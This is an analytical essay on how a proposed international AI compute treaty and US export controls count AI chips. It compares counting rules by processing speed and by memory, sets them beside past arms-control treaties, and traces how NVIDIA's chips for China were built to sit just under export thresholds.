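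Scher and colleagues added the memory test for another reason, to stop people from splitting a forbidden training run among many small clusters. In the simplest version, every cluster holds a complete copy of the model along with its gradients and running averages. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB is enough for a model with 80 billion parameters, and the 106 H20s would have room for one with 636 billion.

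If training speed is the only concern, the memory test restricts the H20 too tightly. Thirteen H20s do arithmetic about as fast as two H100s, so they would need around 60 days to reach 10²² FLOP, compared with a week for 16 H100s. Under a national ceiling that used both tests, a country that held only H20s would reach the memory limit first. Each chip would in effect count as 1.2 H100s, although its arithmetic speed is only 0.15 of an H100's. An H20 therefore counts for eight times as much when "capacity" means memory as when it means arithmetic speed.

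Memory size is also only a rough guide to inference speed. The Groq 3 LPU reads its memory dozens of times as fast as an H100 but has only about 500 MB, so the memory test would allow around 2,560 of these chips. Only the computing test would meaningfully limit their number.

### Why the limit is 16

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because of how long training would take. They estimate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. These estimates assume 8-bit numbers and half of the chips' peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit numbers at the same efficiency, both times would double. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore do a run that needs approval, but a banned one would be impractical.

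The margin is smaller for existing models. The draft bans further training of those models above 10²³ FLOP, a limit the same 16 chips would reach in 73 days.

The limit is also meant to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. However, IAPS estimates that gaming cards offer three to six times the performance per dollar, so reaching the limit with them would cost roughly $80,000 to $170,000.

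A lower limit would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They concede that enforcing even a limit of 16 will be a challenge, although they think the treaty might eventually have to lower it to eight.

*How to Catch a GPU* explains why small clusters are hard to find from outside. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container. One program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller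 ones.

To find clusters near the limit, governments would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and their own police. The draft asks them to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. If that threshold applies to a whole purchase, an order for three RTX 5090s would qualify. A regulator who ignored gaming cards would lose the sales records for hardware that is already hard to detect.

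### Speed limits in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four give numbers for the size of training runs, and three of those also limit computing speed. The conversions to H100s below use the H100's 16-bit speed.

| Proposal | Training ban (FLOP) | Speed that triggers monitoring or licensing (FLOP/s) | Maximum speed (FLOP/s) |
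|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁷ (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ (about 10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁸ (about 1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ (about 100,000 H100s) |

The second row covers *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, using the figures *How to Catch a GPU* gives for it. The third row comes from *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that argues for preventing superintelligence by limiting computation.

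The draft treaty has by far the lowest speed threshold, but it also has the lowest training limit, and an unmonitored owner could break that limit sooner than under either of the other two plans. A cluster at the treaty's threshold could exceed its training limit in two years. A cluster at the threshold in Miotti's plan would take about 320 years to exceed that plan's limit, and one at the threshold in Aguirre's would take 32.

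Aguirre's threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s covers clusters of AI hardware with fast links. According to the essay's *Appendixes*, such a cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data about its use. His maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP/s limits how fast a single AI system may compute its outputs. xAI's Colossus fleet had about twice that speed in June 2025, so xAI could have kept all its chips but could not have used them all for one system. This maximum limits inference itself, and Aguirre does not propose a looser count for inference chips.

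Aguirre also counts some inference as training. When one model generates training data for another, the second model's total includes the computing used to generate the data and to train the first model. An operator who spent months generating training data could not leave that computing out of the total by calling it inference.

Consumer hardware gets no formal exemption. A note in the chapter *How to not build AGI* says most buyers would be unaffected because there is a significant gap between their hardware and advanced AI chips. Another note warns that the overlap between the two could grow as computing gets cheaper. If it does, the speed thresholds would start to cover consumer hardware without any change to the rules.

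A limit in FLOP/s also has to specify how many bits each number uses, a problem that TPP mostly avoids. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's later B200s, which is roughly right if the H100 uses 16-bit numbers and the B200 uses 4-bit ones. The same threshold would be 250 Rubin GPUs at 16-bit speed or 57 at 8-bit speed.

A more recent plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, treats consumer hardware differently. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. Semafor describes it as a call for the US and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Astral Codex Ten's defense of the plan, companies would work under a common computing ceiling. Phones and personal computers would be exempt unless their production was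 on course to reach about twice today's level. Governments could then require tradable permits, have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, or do both. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s. This exemption is easier to defend than a permanent one because it could end if production grew enough, but the threshold applies to total consumer production, so one buyer could build up a stockpile without triggering it.

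### Whether inference capacity is worth limiting

The proposals above would count inference chips mainly because their owners could use them for something forbidden. Some supporters of US export controls also consider inference hardware strategically important in itself.

In April 2025, IFP argued that US controls dated from a time when inference mattered little to frontier development. Developers had since begun using it to generate training data and for reinforcement learning. Reasoning models also give better answers when they use more computing on a problem. IFP cited analysts' estimate that inference would use 4.5 times as much computing as training by 2026.

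Somala's *Ban the H20*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk the month before, makes a similar case but puts more weight on automated research. A laboratory with more inference capacity can run more AI research agents at once, and their discoveries can improve the next generation of agents. Somala thinks even a small initial advantage could compound into a decisive one.

Somala also describes Chinese companies that bought large numbers of chips in 2023 and left them scattered over different sites. Scattered chips are poor for training a large model but work well for inference. The draft treaty does not restrict small clusters because each would take too long to train a dangerous model, but a thousand small clusters can run a thousand copies of an existing model without fast links between them. A ceiling on total capacity would count the chips in all of these clusters.

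Both IFP and Somala support their case by claiming that the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at inference. IFP takes the figure from Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, which was published before the H20 went into mass production. According to Somala, the H20 delivers 20% more tokens per second at its peak, and the delay between tokens is 25% shorter when it serves only a few users at a time. The H20's extra memory bandwidth alone would shorten that delay by about 16%, so something else would have to account for the rest.

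The size of the advantage depends heavily on the workload. Suppose one server has eight H100s and another has eight H20s. Both run the 70 GB model from the earlier examples, and each conversation is long enough to need a 5 GB cache. The H100 server has room for 114 conversations and the H20 server for 139. Each server takes about 24 milliseconds to read through its memory and produce one token per conversation. At best, the H100s generate about 4,800 tokens per second and the H20s about 5,800, roughly a fifth more.

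Now suppose the caches shrink by 90%, as Somala reports for a DeepSeek technique. The H100 server can then handle 1,140 conversations and produce about 48,000 tokens per second. The H20 server has room for even more conversations, but its slower arithmetic limits it to about 17,000 tokens per second. Somala acknowledges that chips like the H100 stay ahead when arithmetic is the limit. The 20% figure is therefore plausible for long conversations and for small numbers of users, but it doesn't hold for every workload.

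Even so, TPP is a poor measure of what a stock of H20s can do at inference. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million of them, which IFP, counting chips, described as more than six times the size of Colossus. By TPP, the order equals about 195,000 H100s, slightly less than Colossus, but by memory bandwidth it is about seven times as large as Colossus. A ceiling that used only TPP would treat the order as one very large data center, although it would be several times more useful than that for running models with long conversations.

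The mismatch is likely to grow. Somala estimates that chips' arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth and capacity have grown by a factor of about 1.6. If that continues, each new generation will count for more TPP relative to its memory. Parties under a TPP ceiling would then have a reason to keep old chips for inference, since Somala thinks a chip one generation old might still deliver 60–70% of the current generation's inference performance.

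IFP and Somala write about competition with China, where any increase in Chinese inference capacity can look like a loss for the US. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous AI has less reason to restrict ordinary chatbots, but it does have reason to restrict inference that produces training data or does AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so that judgment is out of date. Scher and colleagues also warned that governments would have to control inference as well as training once models could substantially automate AI development. A discount for inference chips would then apply to hardware that the treaty needed to restrict.

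### The burden on harmless uses

The main objection to counting every chip by its capacity is that it also restricts harmless work. To limit this, the draft treaty lets an owner hold fewer than 16 H100-equivalents without approval, provided the chips do no prohibited training and the owner isn't hiding a larger cluster by splitting it up or moving chips between sites. Large data centers can stay where they are, in private hands, and keep running existing services such as ChatGPT under monitoring. The treaty's technical body could also allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

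Owners of medium-sized clusters would have to adjust more. A visual-effects studio with 48 RTX 4090s might have to move them to a monitored facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this especially burdensome, because many companies already rent computing power this way. The studio could also sell one card to stay under the limit. A harsher rule requires owners to turn off their chips if inspectors cannot tell whether the chips are doing prohibited work, even if the work is harmless.

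Astral Codex Ten compares the chip rules in Plan A to US rules on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register with the government and accept inspections. The article's rough guess is that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent and move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. Plan A leaves out consumer hardware, so these figures are little help in estimating the burden of counting graphics cards.

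Only part of the draft's answer works for a chip-stock ceiling. Under the draft, a hospital that wants a hundred more H100s to run a permitted model can have them if it accepts monitoring, and nobody else has to give any up unless production limits are in force. Under a ceiling, those chips use up part of the allowance even if monitoring shows that their use is harmless.

The exemption for small holdings is easier to carry over. A ceiling could count every chip in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and ignore the rest, which would leave out most home computers without exempting any type of chip. Someone could try to evade the ceiling by spreading inference over many small sites. But the memory test would limit each site to 13 H20s, so hiding the 1.3 million that Chinese companies ordered would take 100,000 sites.

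## What different counting rules make of the same chips

A hypothetical country owns 100,000 H100s, 500,000 H20s and a million RTX 4090s. Each chip's weight comes from its real specifications. By speed, an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 and an RTX 4090 as 0.334. By memory, an H20 counts as 1.2 H100s and an RTX 4090 as 0.3.

The table shows what the stock comes to, in H100-equivalents, under six rules.

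| Counting rule | 100,000 H100s | 500,000 H20s | 1,000,000 RTX 4090s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed (TPP) | × 1 = 100,000 | × 0.15 = 75,000 | × 0.334 = 334,000 | 509,000 |
| Memory | × 1 = 100,000 | × 1.2 = 600,000 | × 0.3 = 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Higher of the two for each chip | × 1 = 100,000 | × 1.2 = 600,000 | × 0.334 = 334,000 | 1,034,000 |
| Speed, consumer cards exempt | × 1 = 100,000 | × 0.15 = 75,000 | × 0 = 0 | 175,000 |
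| Speed, consumer cards exempt, H20s at half | × 1 = 100,000 | × 0.075 = 37,500 | × 0 = 0 | 137,500 |
| Speed, both exempt | × 1 = 100,000 | × 0 = 0 | × 0 = 0 | 100,000 |

The highest total is ten times the lowest. Under a ceiling of 500,000, the country would be slightly over the limit if chips were counted by speed, and would have to give up about 27,000 graphics cards to comply. If chips were counted by memory, it would be at twice the limit. If both H20s and graphics cards were exempt, the country could buy another 400,000 H100s, which would bring its real computing speed to 909,000 H100-equivalents.

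The count also depends on whether the regulator compares speed and memory for each chip or for the whole stock. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues applies its test to a cluster's totals, which lets chips with opposite strengths balance each other. On that basis, about 521,000 H20s and 104,000 Rubin GPUs would just reach a limit of one million on both total speed and total memory. If each chip is instead counted at the higher of its speed and memory weights, the same stock comes to about 1.55 million.

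### What a party at its ceiling would buy

A party that has reached its limit can still gain by replacing its chips with ones that do more useful work per unit of allowance. Manufacturers would have a reason to design such chips.

Under a count by speed, the best swap is to chips with more memory bandwidth, since H20s offer eight times as much bandwidth per unit of allowance as H100s. A manufacturer can also lower a chip's counted speed without changing the rest of the chip. NVIDIA did this with the RTX 5090D, a version of its top gaming card for China. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*, the advertised AI speed fell from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations per second, while the other specifications stayed almost the same. That would cut the card's weight in the count from 0.42 to 0.30, with little effect on how fast it generates text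 for a single user.

A count by memory favors chips that are fast relative to their memory. A Rubin GPU counts as 3.6 H100s by memory but is as fast as 8.85, so a party could more than double its total speed by replacing H100s with Rubins, without raising its count. This advantage is likely to grow, because speed improves faster than memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives doubling times of 1.43 years for 16-bit speed and about 3.3 to 3.4 years for memory. At those rates, chips five years newer would have about 11 times the speed but less than three times the memory, so a party could roughly quadruple its total speed under an unchanged memory ceiling.

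Owners can also get around a memory count with software. Training a model with 7 billion parameters normally takes about 112 GB of memory. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) trains one on a 16 GB gaming card by keeping most of the data in the computer's ordinary memory and moving it to the card as needed. It also stores some of the data in shorter numbers, so the computer needs only about 54 GB. *MegaTrain* (2026) uses a similar method to train a 14-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090, a 24 GB card from 2020. A regulator who counted only the memory on AI chips would miss this capacity, but counting ordinary memory too would bring in almost every server in the country.

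Counting each chip by the higher of its speed and memory relative to an H100 prevents both kinds of swap, but it favors chips with the same proportions as an H100. An H200 would count as 1.76 H100s because it has more memory, although its arithmetic is no faster. Manufacturers would have a reason to keep the H100's ratio of memory to speed even where another ratio worked better. They could also raise memory bandwidth without making a chip count for more.

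Discounts create much larger incentives. If H20s count at half weight, giving up one H100 makes room for 13 H20s, which together have almost twice the arithmetic speed and about 16 times the memory bandwidth of the H100. If graphics cards are exempt, a party can add them without giving up anything, limited only by money, electricity and the supply of cards.

Money may not be much of an obstacle. IFP argues that performance per dollar matters more for a whole cluster than the speed of each chip, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of an RTX 5090 at $0.31 an hour and that of an H200 at $4.00. At those prices, the gaming card provides about 2.7 times as much computing per dollar. The comparison somewhat favors the gaming card, because $0.31 is the cost of owning it over five years, while $4.00 is a rental price.

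### Weights from measured training speed

Rated speed can be a poor guide to how fast a chip trains. *Asuka-FM* (2026) gives a rated speed of about 150 TFLOP/s for both the RTX 4090, a gaming card, and the A40, an older data-center card, but the RTX 4090 trained the same image-generation model 1.97 times as fast. Chips with equal TPP can also train at different speeds. In *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), an H200 running at 700 watts processed 34,107 tokens per second in training and an H100 processed 30,271, but the H100 was faster at low power limits.

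A regulator could instead run a standard training job on each type of chip and divide the result by the H100's. Published results give a rough idea of what this would produce. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, gives 45,000 tokens per second for a 6-billion-parameter model on four H100s. At six operations per parameter per token, each H100 did about 405 TFLOP/s of useful work. Schultheis and Alistarh trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s, using their own software and the existing package LLaMA-Factory.

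| Software on the RTX 4090s | Tokens per second, four cards | Useful TFLOP/s per card | Weight against the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Factory | 6,900 | 72 | 0.18 |
| LLMQ, 16-bit | 10,900 | 114 | 0.28 |
| LLMQ, mostly 8-bit | 16,500 | 173 | 0.43 |

The same card's weight more than doubles with better software, and its weight by TPP, 0.334, falls within the range. The last row favors the gaming card because the H100 result is rated against 16-bit speed. If 8-bit arithmetic sped up the H100s by the same proportion, the weight would go back to 0.28. The weight also depends on the size of the test model. *Neurograf v1* reports that the H100s reached about 50% of their peak speed on medium-sized models and less on the smallest and largest. With the H100 at 50%, the weight in the last row would be 0.35.

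If a regulator had set the weight at 0.18, based on LLaMA-Factory, the million cards in the invented stock would count as 180,000 H100-equivalents. When LLMQ came out, their owners could have done the work of 280,000 H100s without buying any hardware, at least on jobs that fit on four cards. If the regulator then raised the weight to 0.28, a country with this stock that had been exactly at its ceiling would immediately be 100,000 H100-equivalents over it.

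Software improvements can make the weights wrong because they speed up some chips more than others, helping most on chips that have the problem they solve. An equal speedup would keep the weights correct, although the ceiling would allow more training overall. RTX 4090s can't send data directly to each other, and Schultheis and Alistarh found a faster way to pass it through the computer's memory. On a 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the speed of four RTX 4090s from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second. Four L40S cards, a professional model that can exchange data directly, went from 9,500 to only 9,900. The H20 has the opposite profile, with slow arithmetic and fast links. *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* (2025) presents a training schedule that reduces time lost to communication. The schedule helped H20s far less than A800s, another NVIDIA chip.

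New chips are likely to start with weights that are too low, because developers haven't yet learned to use them well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on NVIDIA's B300 at 21% of peak 16-bit speed, even after optimization. That is about 470 TFLOP/s, which gives the B300 a weight of 1.2, although its rated 16-bit speed is nearly 2.3 times the H100's. According to IFP, a B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so a weight based on 8-bit training could also be too low by a factor of three if 4-bit training became practical.

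The right weight also depends on how many chips work together. Luo and colleagues trained a model on RTX 5090s and got 238 TFLOP/s per card with 24 cards but 192 TFLOP/s per card with 96 cards, because exchanging gradients took up more of each step.

Someone would have to run these tests, and a chip's owners would benefit if the tests showed it to be slow. A developer with unusually efficient software would have a strong reason to hide it from the regulator. According to Baker and colleagues, estimating the best efficiency a given cluster can achieve on a given job is an open research problem.

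Revising the weights would be difficult politically too. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. If the same procedure applied to counting weights, a country with many H20s could block an increase in their weight. Rated speed doesn't change when software does, so a regulator could accept errors like the one for the A40 to avoid these disputes.

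### Bombers that counted as one warhead

Nuclear arms control has used a deliberately low count for one type of weapon, the heavy bomber. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Under the treaty text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, each deployed missile counts as the number of warheads actually on it, but each deployed heavy bomber counts as one warhead, whatever it can carry. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) pointed out that a base with 22 B-52 bombers would count as 22 weapons even if it held hundreds. According to the encyclopedia article *New START*, this rule meant a side could exceed 1,550 by a few hundred warheads before the treaty expired in February 2026. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all.

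The reason for the rule resembles the argument for exempting graphics cards. US officials told the Federation of American Scientists that they had wanted to count the bombers' real weapons, but that Russia refused in order to avoid on-site inspections. The Federation also describes how an earlier counting rule changed behavior. Under the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States counted weapons stored at bomber bases, and over five years it moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from those bases to central storage. Chip owners might likewise move graphics cards if a rule counted them only in certain places.

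The comparison fails in an important respect, because New START also limited the number of bombers. Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* gives limits of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers when those not deployed are included. By limiting bombers, the treaty also limited how many of their weapons could go uncounted. A chip ceiling that exempted graphics cards would have no second limit of this kind unless the regulator added one. Bombers are also poorly suited to a surprise attack, because they take hours to reach their targets and can turn back. They cannot be converted into missiles, whereas an H20 can switch from answering customers' questions to training a model the same day.

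The earlier START I treaty came closer to a system of counting weights. It associated each type of missile and bomber with a set number of warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. It also capped the combined throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles (the weight they can carry toward their targets) at 3,600 metric tons, according to the text published by the US State Department. A chip treaty could copy this by counting inference chips at a discount toward one limit, while a second limit caps the total TPP of all chips at full weight.

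### Cruisers built to the limit

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships, but the negotiators could not agree on a total for smaller warships. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, they instead limited each ship to 10,000 tons and guns of no more than 8 inches. They based these figures on Britain's existing Hawkins class. Navies soon adopted the maximum as the standard for a new type of ship, the "treaty cruiser", and could build as many as they could afford.

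Aircraft carriers were limited both in total tonnage and in the size of each ship. The United States and Britain were each allowed 135,000 tons in total, and a single carrier could normally displace up to 27,000 tons. The treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924) let each navy build up to two carriers of 33,000 tons if it stayed within its total. To stop navies from passing off battleships as carriers, the treaty also limited the number and size of a carrier's guns. A discount for inference chips would need a comparable test, based on a feature that matters for training but isn't needed for inference.

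A limit on ships, like one on chips, does not restrict what its unit of measurement leaves out. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) excludes fuel and reserve water from a ship's standard displacement. A navy could therefore give a ship more fuel for longer voyages without using up its allowance, much as a chipmaker can add memory under a ceiling based on TPP.

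The cruiser limit resembles a threshold for individual chips, such as the US export limit behind the H20, more than a ceiling on a country's stock. Under a full count by capacity, chipmakers would have no particular size to build up to, because a slightly faster chip would count for slightly more. Chips also differ from ships because seven H20s can do the arithmetic of one H100 if the software divides the work well, whereas a navy can't combine several cruisers into a battleship.

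If a limit on chip stocks exempted graphics cards below a performance threshold, such as a TPP of 4,800, manufacturers would sell cards just under it and a country could hold any number of them. The same problem arose with cruisers, which navies could build in any number below a size limit until the London treaty capped the total cruiser tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan.

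## How chips were designed to fit under US export thresholds

Since October 2022, the United States has set performance limits on the AI chips that companies may sell to China without a license. NVIDIA has repeatedly designed chips to fit just under these limits, much as navies in the 1920s built cruisers to fit just under treaty limits. The US limits apply to each chip and don't restrict how many a buyer may hold, but a ceiling on chip stocks would need a similar threshold if it exempted inference chips or gaming cards.

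### The 2022 rule and slower links

The Commerce Department issued its first rule on AI chips on October 7, 2022. In the Federal Register, officials wrote that they wanted to keep China from using advanced computing for weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. Exporters needed a license to send certain chips to China, and officials would presume denial for most applications.

The rule covered a chip only if its processing speed reached 4,800, measured in nearly the same way as today's TPP, and it could exchange data at 600 GB/s or more in total across all its connections except those to memory. According to the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the second condition included chips that someone could program to reach that transfer rate. A manufacturer therefore couldn't avoid the rule by limiting the transfer rate with a software setting that the buyer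 could undo.

Both limits closely matched the A100, NVIDIA's leading data-center chip before the H100. NVIDIA lists the A100 at 312 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 4,992, 4% above the speed limit. It lists the chip's NVLink connection at up to 600 GB/s, which was enough on its own to reach the interconnect limit. Because the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, NVIDIA could avoid it by reducing either figure.

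To fit under the threshold, NVIDIA slowed the chip's links and left its processing speed alone. *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a product guide from the server maker Lenovo, lists only one difference between the A100 and the A800, its replacement for China, which is an NVLink speed of 400 GB/s instead of 600. NVIDIA gives the same 400 GB/s for a workstation version of the A800. The A800's PCIe connection adds 64 GB/s, for a total of 464. Its TPP stayed at 4,992, above the limit on processing speed. Peddie's *Nvidia satisfies US export controls with GPU for China* reported that production had begun in the third quarter of 2022, so the chip was ready almost as soon as the rule took effect.

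NVIDIA then did the same to the H100. Engineers at DeepSeek, which trained models on the resulting H800, give its NVLink speed as 400 GB/s, compared with 900 for the H100. NVIDIA also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. NVIDIA did not slow the arithmetic that AI uses, so the H800's TPP was still 15,824, more than three times the limit.

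Slower links slow training only modestly. In the earlier example of 1,024 chips training a model with 70 billion parameters, the arithmetic for one step takes about 1.7 seconds. Sending the gradients takes another 0.3 seconds at the H100's link speed and 0.7 seconds at the H800's, so the whole step takes about 20% longer with the H800's links. Software can hide part of the delay by sending some gradients while the chips are still calculating others, and a buyer could make up the rest with a few more chips.

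The 2022 rule was easy to avoid because a chip needed a license only if it exceeded the limits on both arithmetic speed and link speed, so NVIDIA only had to slow the H800's links. If exceeding either limit had been enough, NVIDIA would also have had to cut the chip's arithmetic speed by more than two-thirds. A ceiling based on total processing performance (TPP) would have counted the H800 as one full H100, so NVIDIA would have gained nothing by slowing its links.

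### The 2023 rule

A year later, the department rewrote the definition. Officials explained in the Federal Register that some chips outside the old rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, announced that it was removing interconnect speed as a test and adding performance density. (One of its replies to public comments says that it is keeping the interconnect test, but the new definition of the restricted chips doesn't contain one.)

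The A800 and H800 needed licenses once arithmetic speed alone was enough to trigger the rule. Lenovo had withdrawn the A800 by October 26, nine days after the announcement. By IFP's count, the H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months.

A limit on performance density keeps chipmakers from avoiding a per-chip performance limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If NVIDIA divided an H100, which has an area of 814 mm² and a TPP of 15,824, into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the limit of 4,800. A customer could then buy four. But each would have the same performance density (TPP divided by area) as the H100, about 19.4, so a limit on density would apply to them too.

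The details of the formula make it harder to manipulate. CSET notes that the area includes a chip's caches (small built-in memories) but not the stacks of memory packaged beside it. The area also excludes circuits made with older transistor designs, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding cheap, outdated silicon. The rule adds up everything on a circuit board, so a company can't put several weak chips on one board and have the government assess them separately.

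Officials could have covered smaller chips by lowering the TPP limit alone, from 4,800 to 1,600. According to CSET, that would also have covered discontinued data-center chips and gaming cards, which the government didn't want to control. So the rule also uses density to separate modern chips from old ones, and a further test to identify data-center chips. It combines the three criteria as follows for exports to China.

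| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 4,800 or more | Any | A license, usually refused |
| Data center | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A license, usually refused |
| Data center | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice |
| Data center | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice |
| Data center | All other combinations | | Nothing under this rule |
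| Not data center | 4,800 or more | Any | Advance notice |
| Not data center | Below 4,800 | Any | Nothing under this rule |

An exporter who gives advance notice must have a written purchase order and then wait 25 days while the government decides whether to object. One notice covers every shipment under the same order. Exporters may not use this process to supply military users. CSET calls this process an expedited license, and wrote in 2023 that nobody yet knew what standard officials would apply.

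The bureau said it wanted to hear about the data-center chips in the middle rows because "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use them to train large AI systems, even though they were less powerful. It did not explain why a chip slightly below the thresholds for those rows would be less useful to such a buyer.

### The H20 and the limits it avoids

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368. Its die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, is as large as the H100's, which gives it a performance density of about 2.9. The license rows don't apply, because its TPP is well below 4,800 and its density is well below 5.92. The first notice row covers its density but starts at a TPP of 2,400, which is 32 points above the H20's. The other notice row covers its TPP but starts at a density of 3.2. NVIDIA could therefore sell the chip to Chinese data centers without notifying the US government.

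This required a large die. Disabled circuits still count toward a chip's area, so lowering an H100's speed lowers its density in the same proportion. A chip with the same TPP of 2,368 but a die smaller than 740 mm² would have had a density above 3.2. The density test made compliance expensive because NVIDIA had to use as much advanced silicon as in an H100 for a chip with 15% of the speed.

The new definition did not limit memory or interconnect, so NVIDIA could restore the 900 GB/s NVLink speed it had cut on the H800. It also gave the H20 the large memory and high bandwidth that make it good at inference. Officials had written the rule with training in mind and left out the specifications that matter most for running a finished model.

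NVIDIA planned two smaller data-center chips for China alongside the H20, and each came close to a different limit. Based on speeds reported in the trade press, the L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.14, just under the limit of 3.2. The L2 has a higher density, about 5.2, but its TPP is 1,544, and the density limit applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

### The data-center distinction and gaming cards

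The RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,285. If NVIDIA had designed or marketed it for data centers, a Chinese buyer would have needed a regular license, which officials would probably have refused. Because NVIDIA sells it for gaming, the exporter only has to give advance notice, and only for shipments to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. In one of CSET's examples, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Baidu could receive RTX 4090s in Vietnam without a license.

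According to CSET, officials and lawyers would classify a product by looking at whether the chip has features meant for data centers, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and at how the company presents it in datasheets and press releases. Both depend on the manufacturer's choices, so the classification doesn't change if a customer later trains models on a thousand gaming cards in a warehouse.

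At the end of 2023, NVIDIA released a version of the RTX 4090 for China that needed neither a license nor a notice. The RTX 4090D has 14,592 processing cores, 11% fewer than the original's 16,384, and the same 24 GB of memory and memory bandwidth. At the same clock speed, its TPP is about 4,708. Its density of about 7.7 is far above the 5.92 threshold, so it would have needed a regular license if it hadn't been labeled a consumer card.

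The RTX 5090D followed in early 2025. The cut in its AI speed lowered its TPP to 4,750, 29% below that of the RTX 5090. The reduction in the previous generation was 11%. A fixed limit becomes stricter as ordinary products improve. The bureau had said that the exception for other chips was meant to keep the rule from covering more of them over time, but with the limit constant at 4,800, the exception could only delay that expansion.

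The seven designs and the limits they avoided are as follows. The interconnect totals include each chip's PCIe connection.

| Chip for China | Limit | Chip's figure | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Interconnect of 600 GB/s | 464 GB/s | 23% |
| H800 | Interconnect of 600 GB/s | 528 GB/s | 12% |
| H20 | TPP of 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Density of 3.2 | 3.14 | 2% |
| L2 | TPP of 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% |
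| RTX 4090D | TPP of 4,800 | 4,708 | 1.9% |
| RTX 5090D | TPP of 4,800 | 4,750 | 1.0% |

### The H20's licenses and sales

IFP estimated in April 2025 that China already had about a million H20s, in addition to the 1.3 million that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had on order for $16 billion. All of these sales could be legal because the thresholds applied to each chip and did not limit the total number sold.

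A separate US rule bars exporters from supplying certain chips for use in a Chinese "supercomputer", which the regulations define by the performance of the whole installation. The rule also covers chips too slow for the main thresholds, including the H20. IFP calculated that, to comply, the three companies would have had to spread their order over about 500 data centers, each with fewer than roughly 2,700 chips. It thought this unlikely because AI companies gain so much from putting their chips together. It also argued that Tencent had probably already built a larger cluster.

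The government acted on the same grounds. Shortly after IFP published its analysis, NVIDIA disclosed that it now needed a license to sell the H20 to China because of the risk that the chips would end up in supercomputers. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect speed or both. Officials had thus restored the interconnect criterion they dropped in 2023 and added one for memory bandwidth, which had made the H20 attractive.

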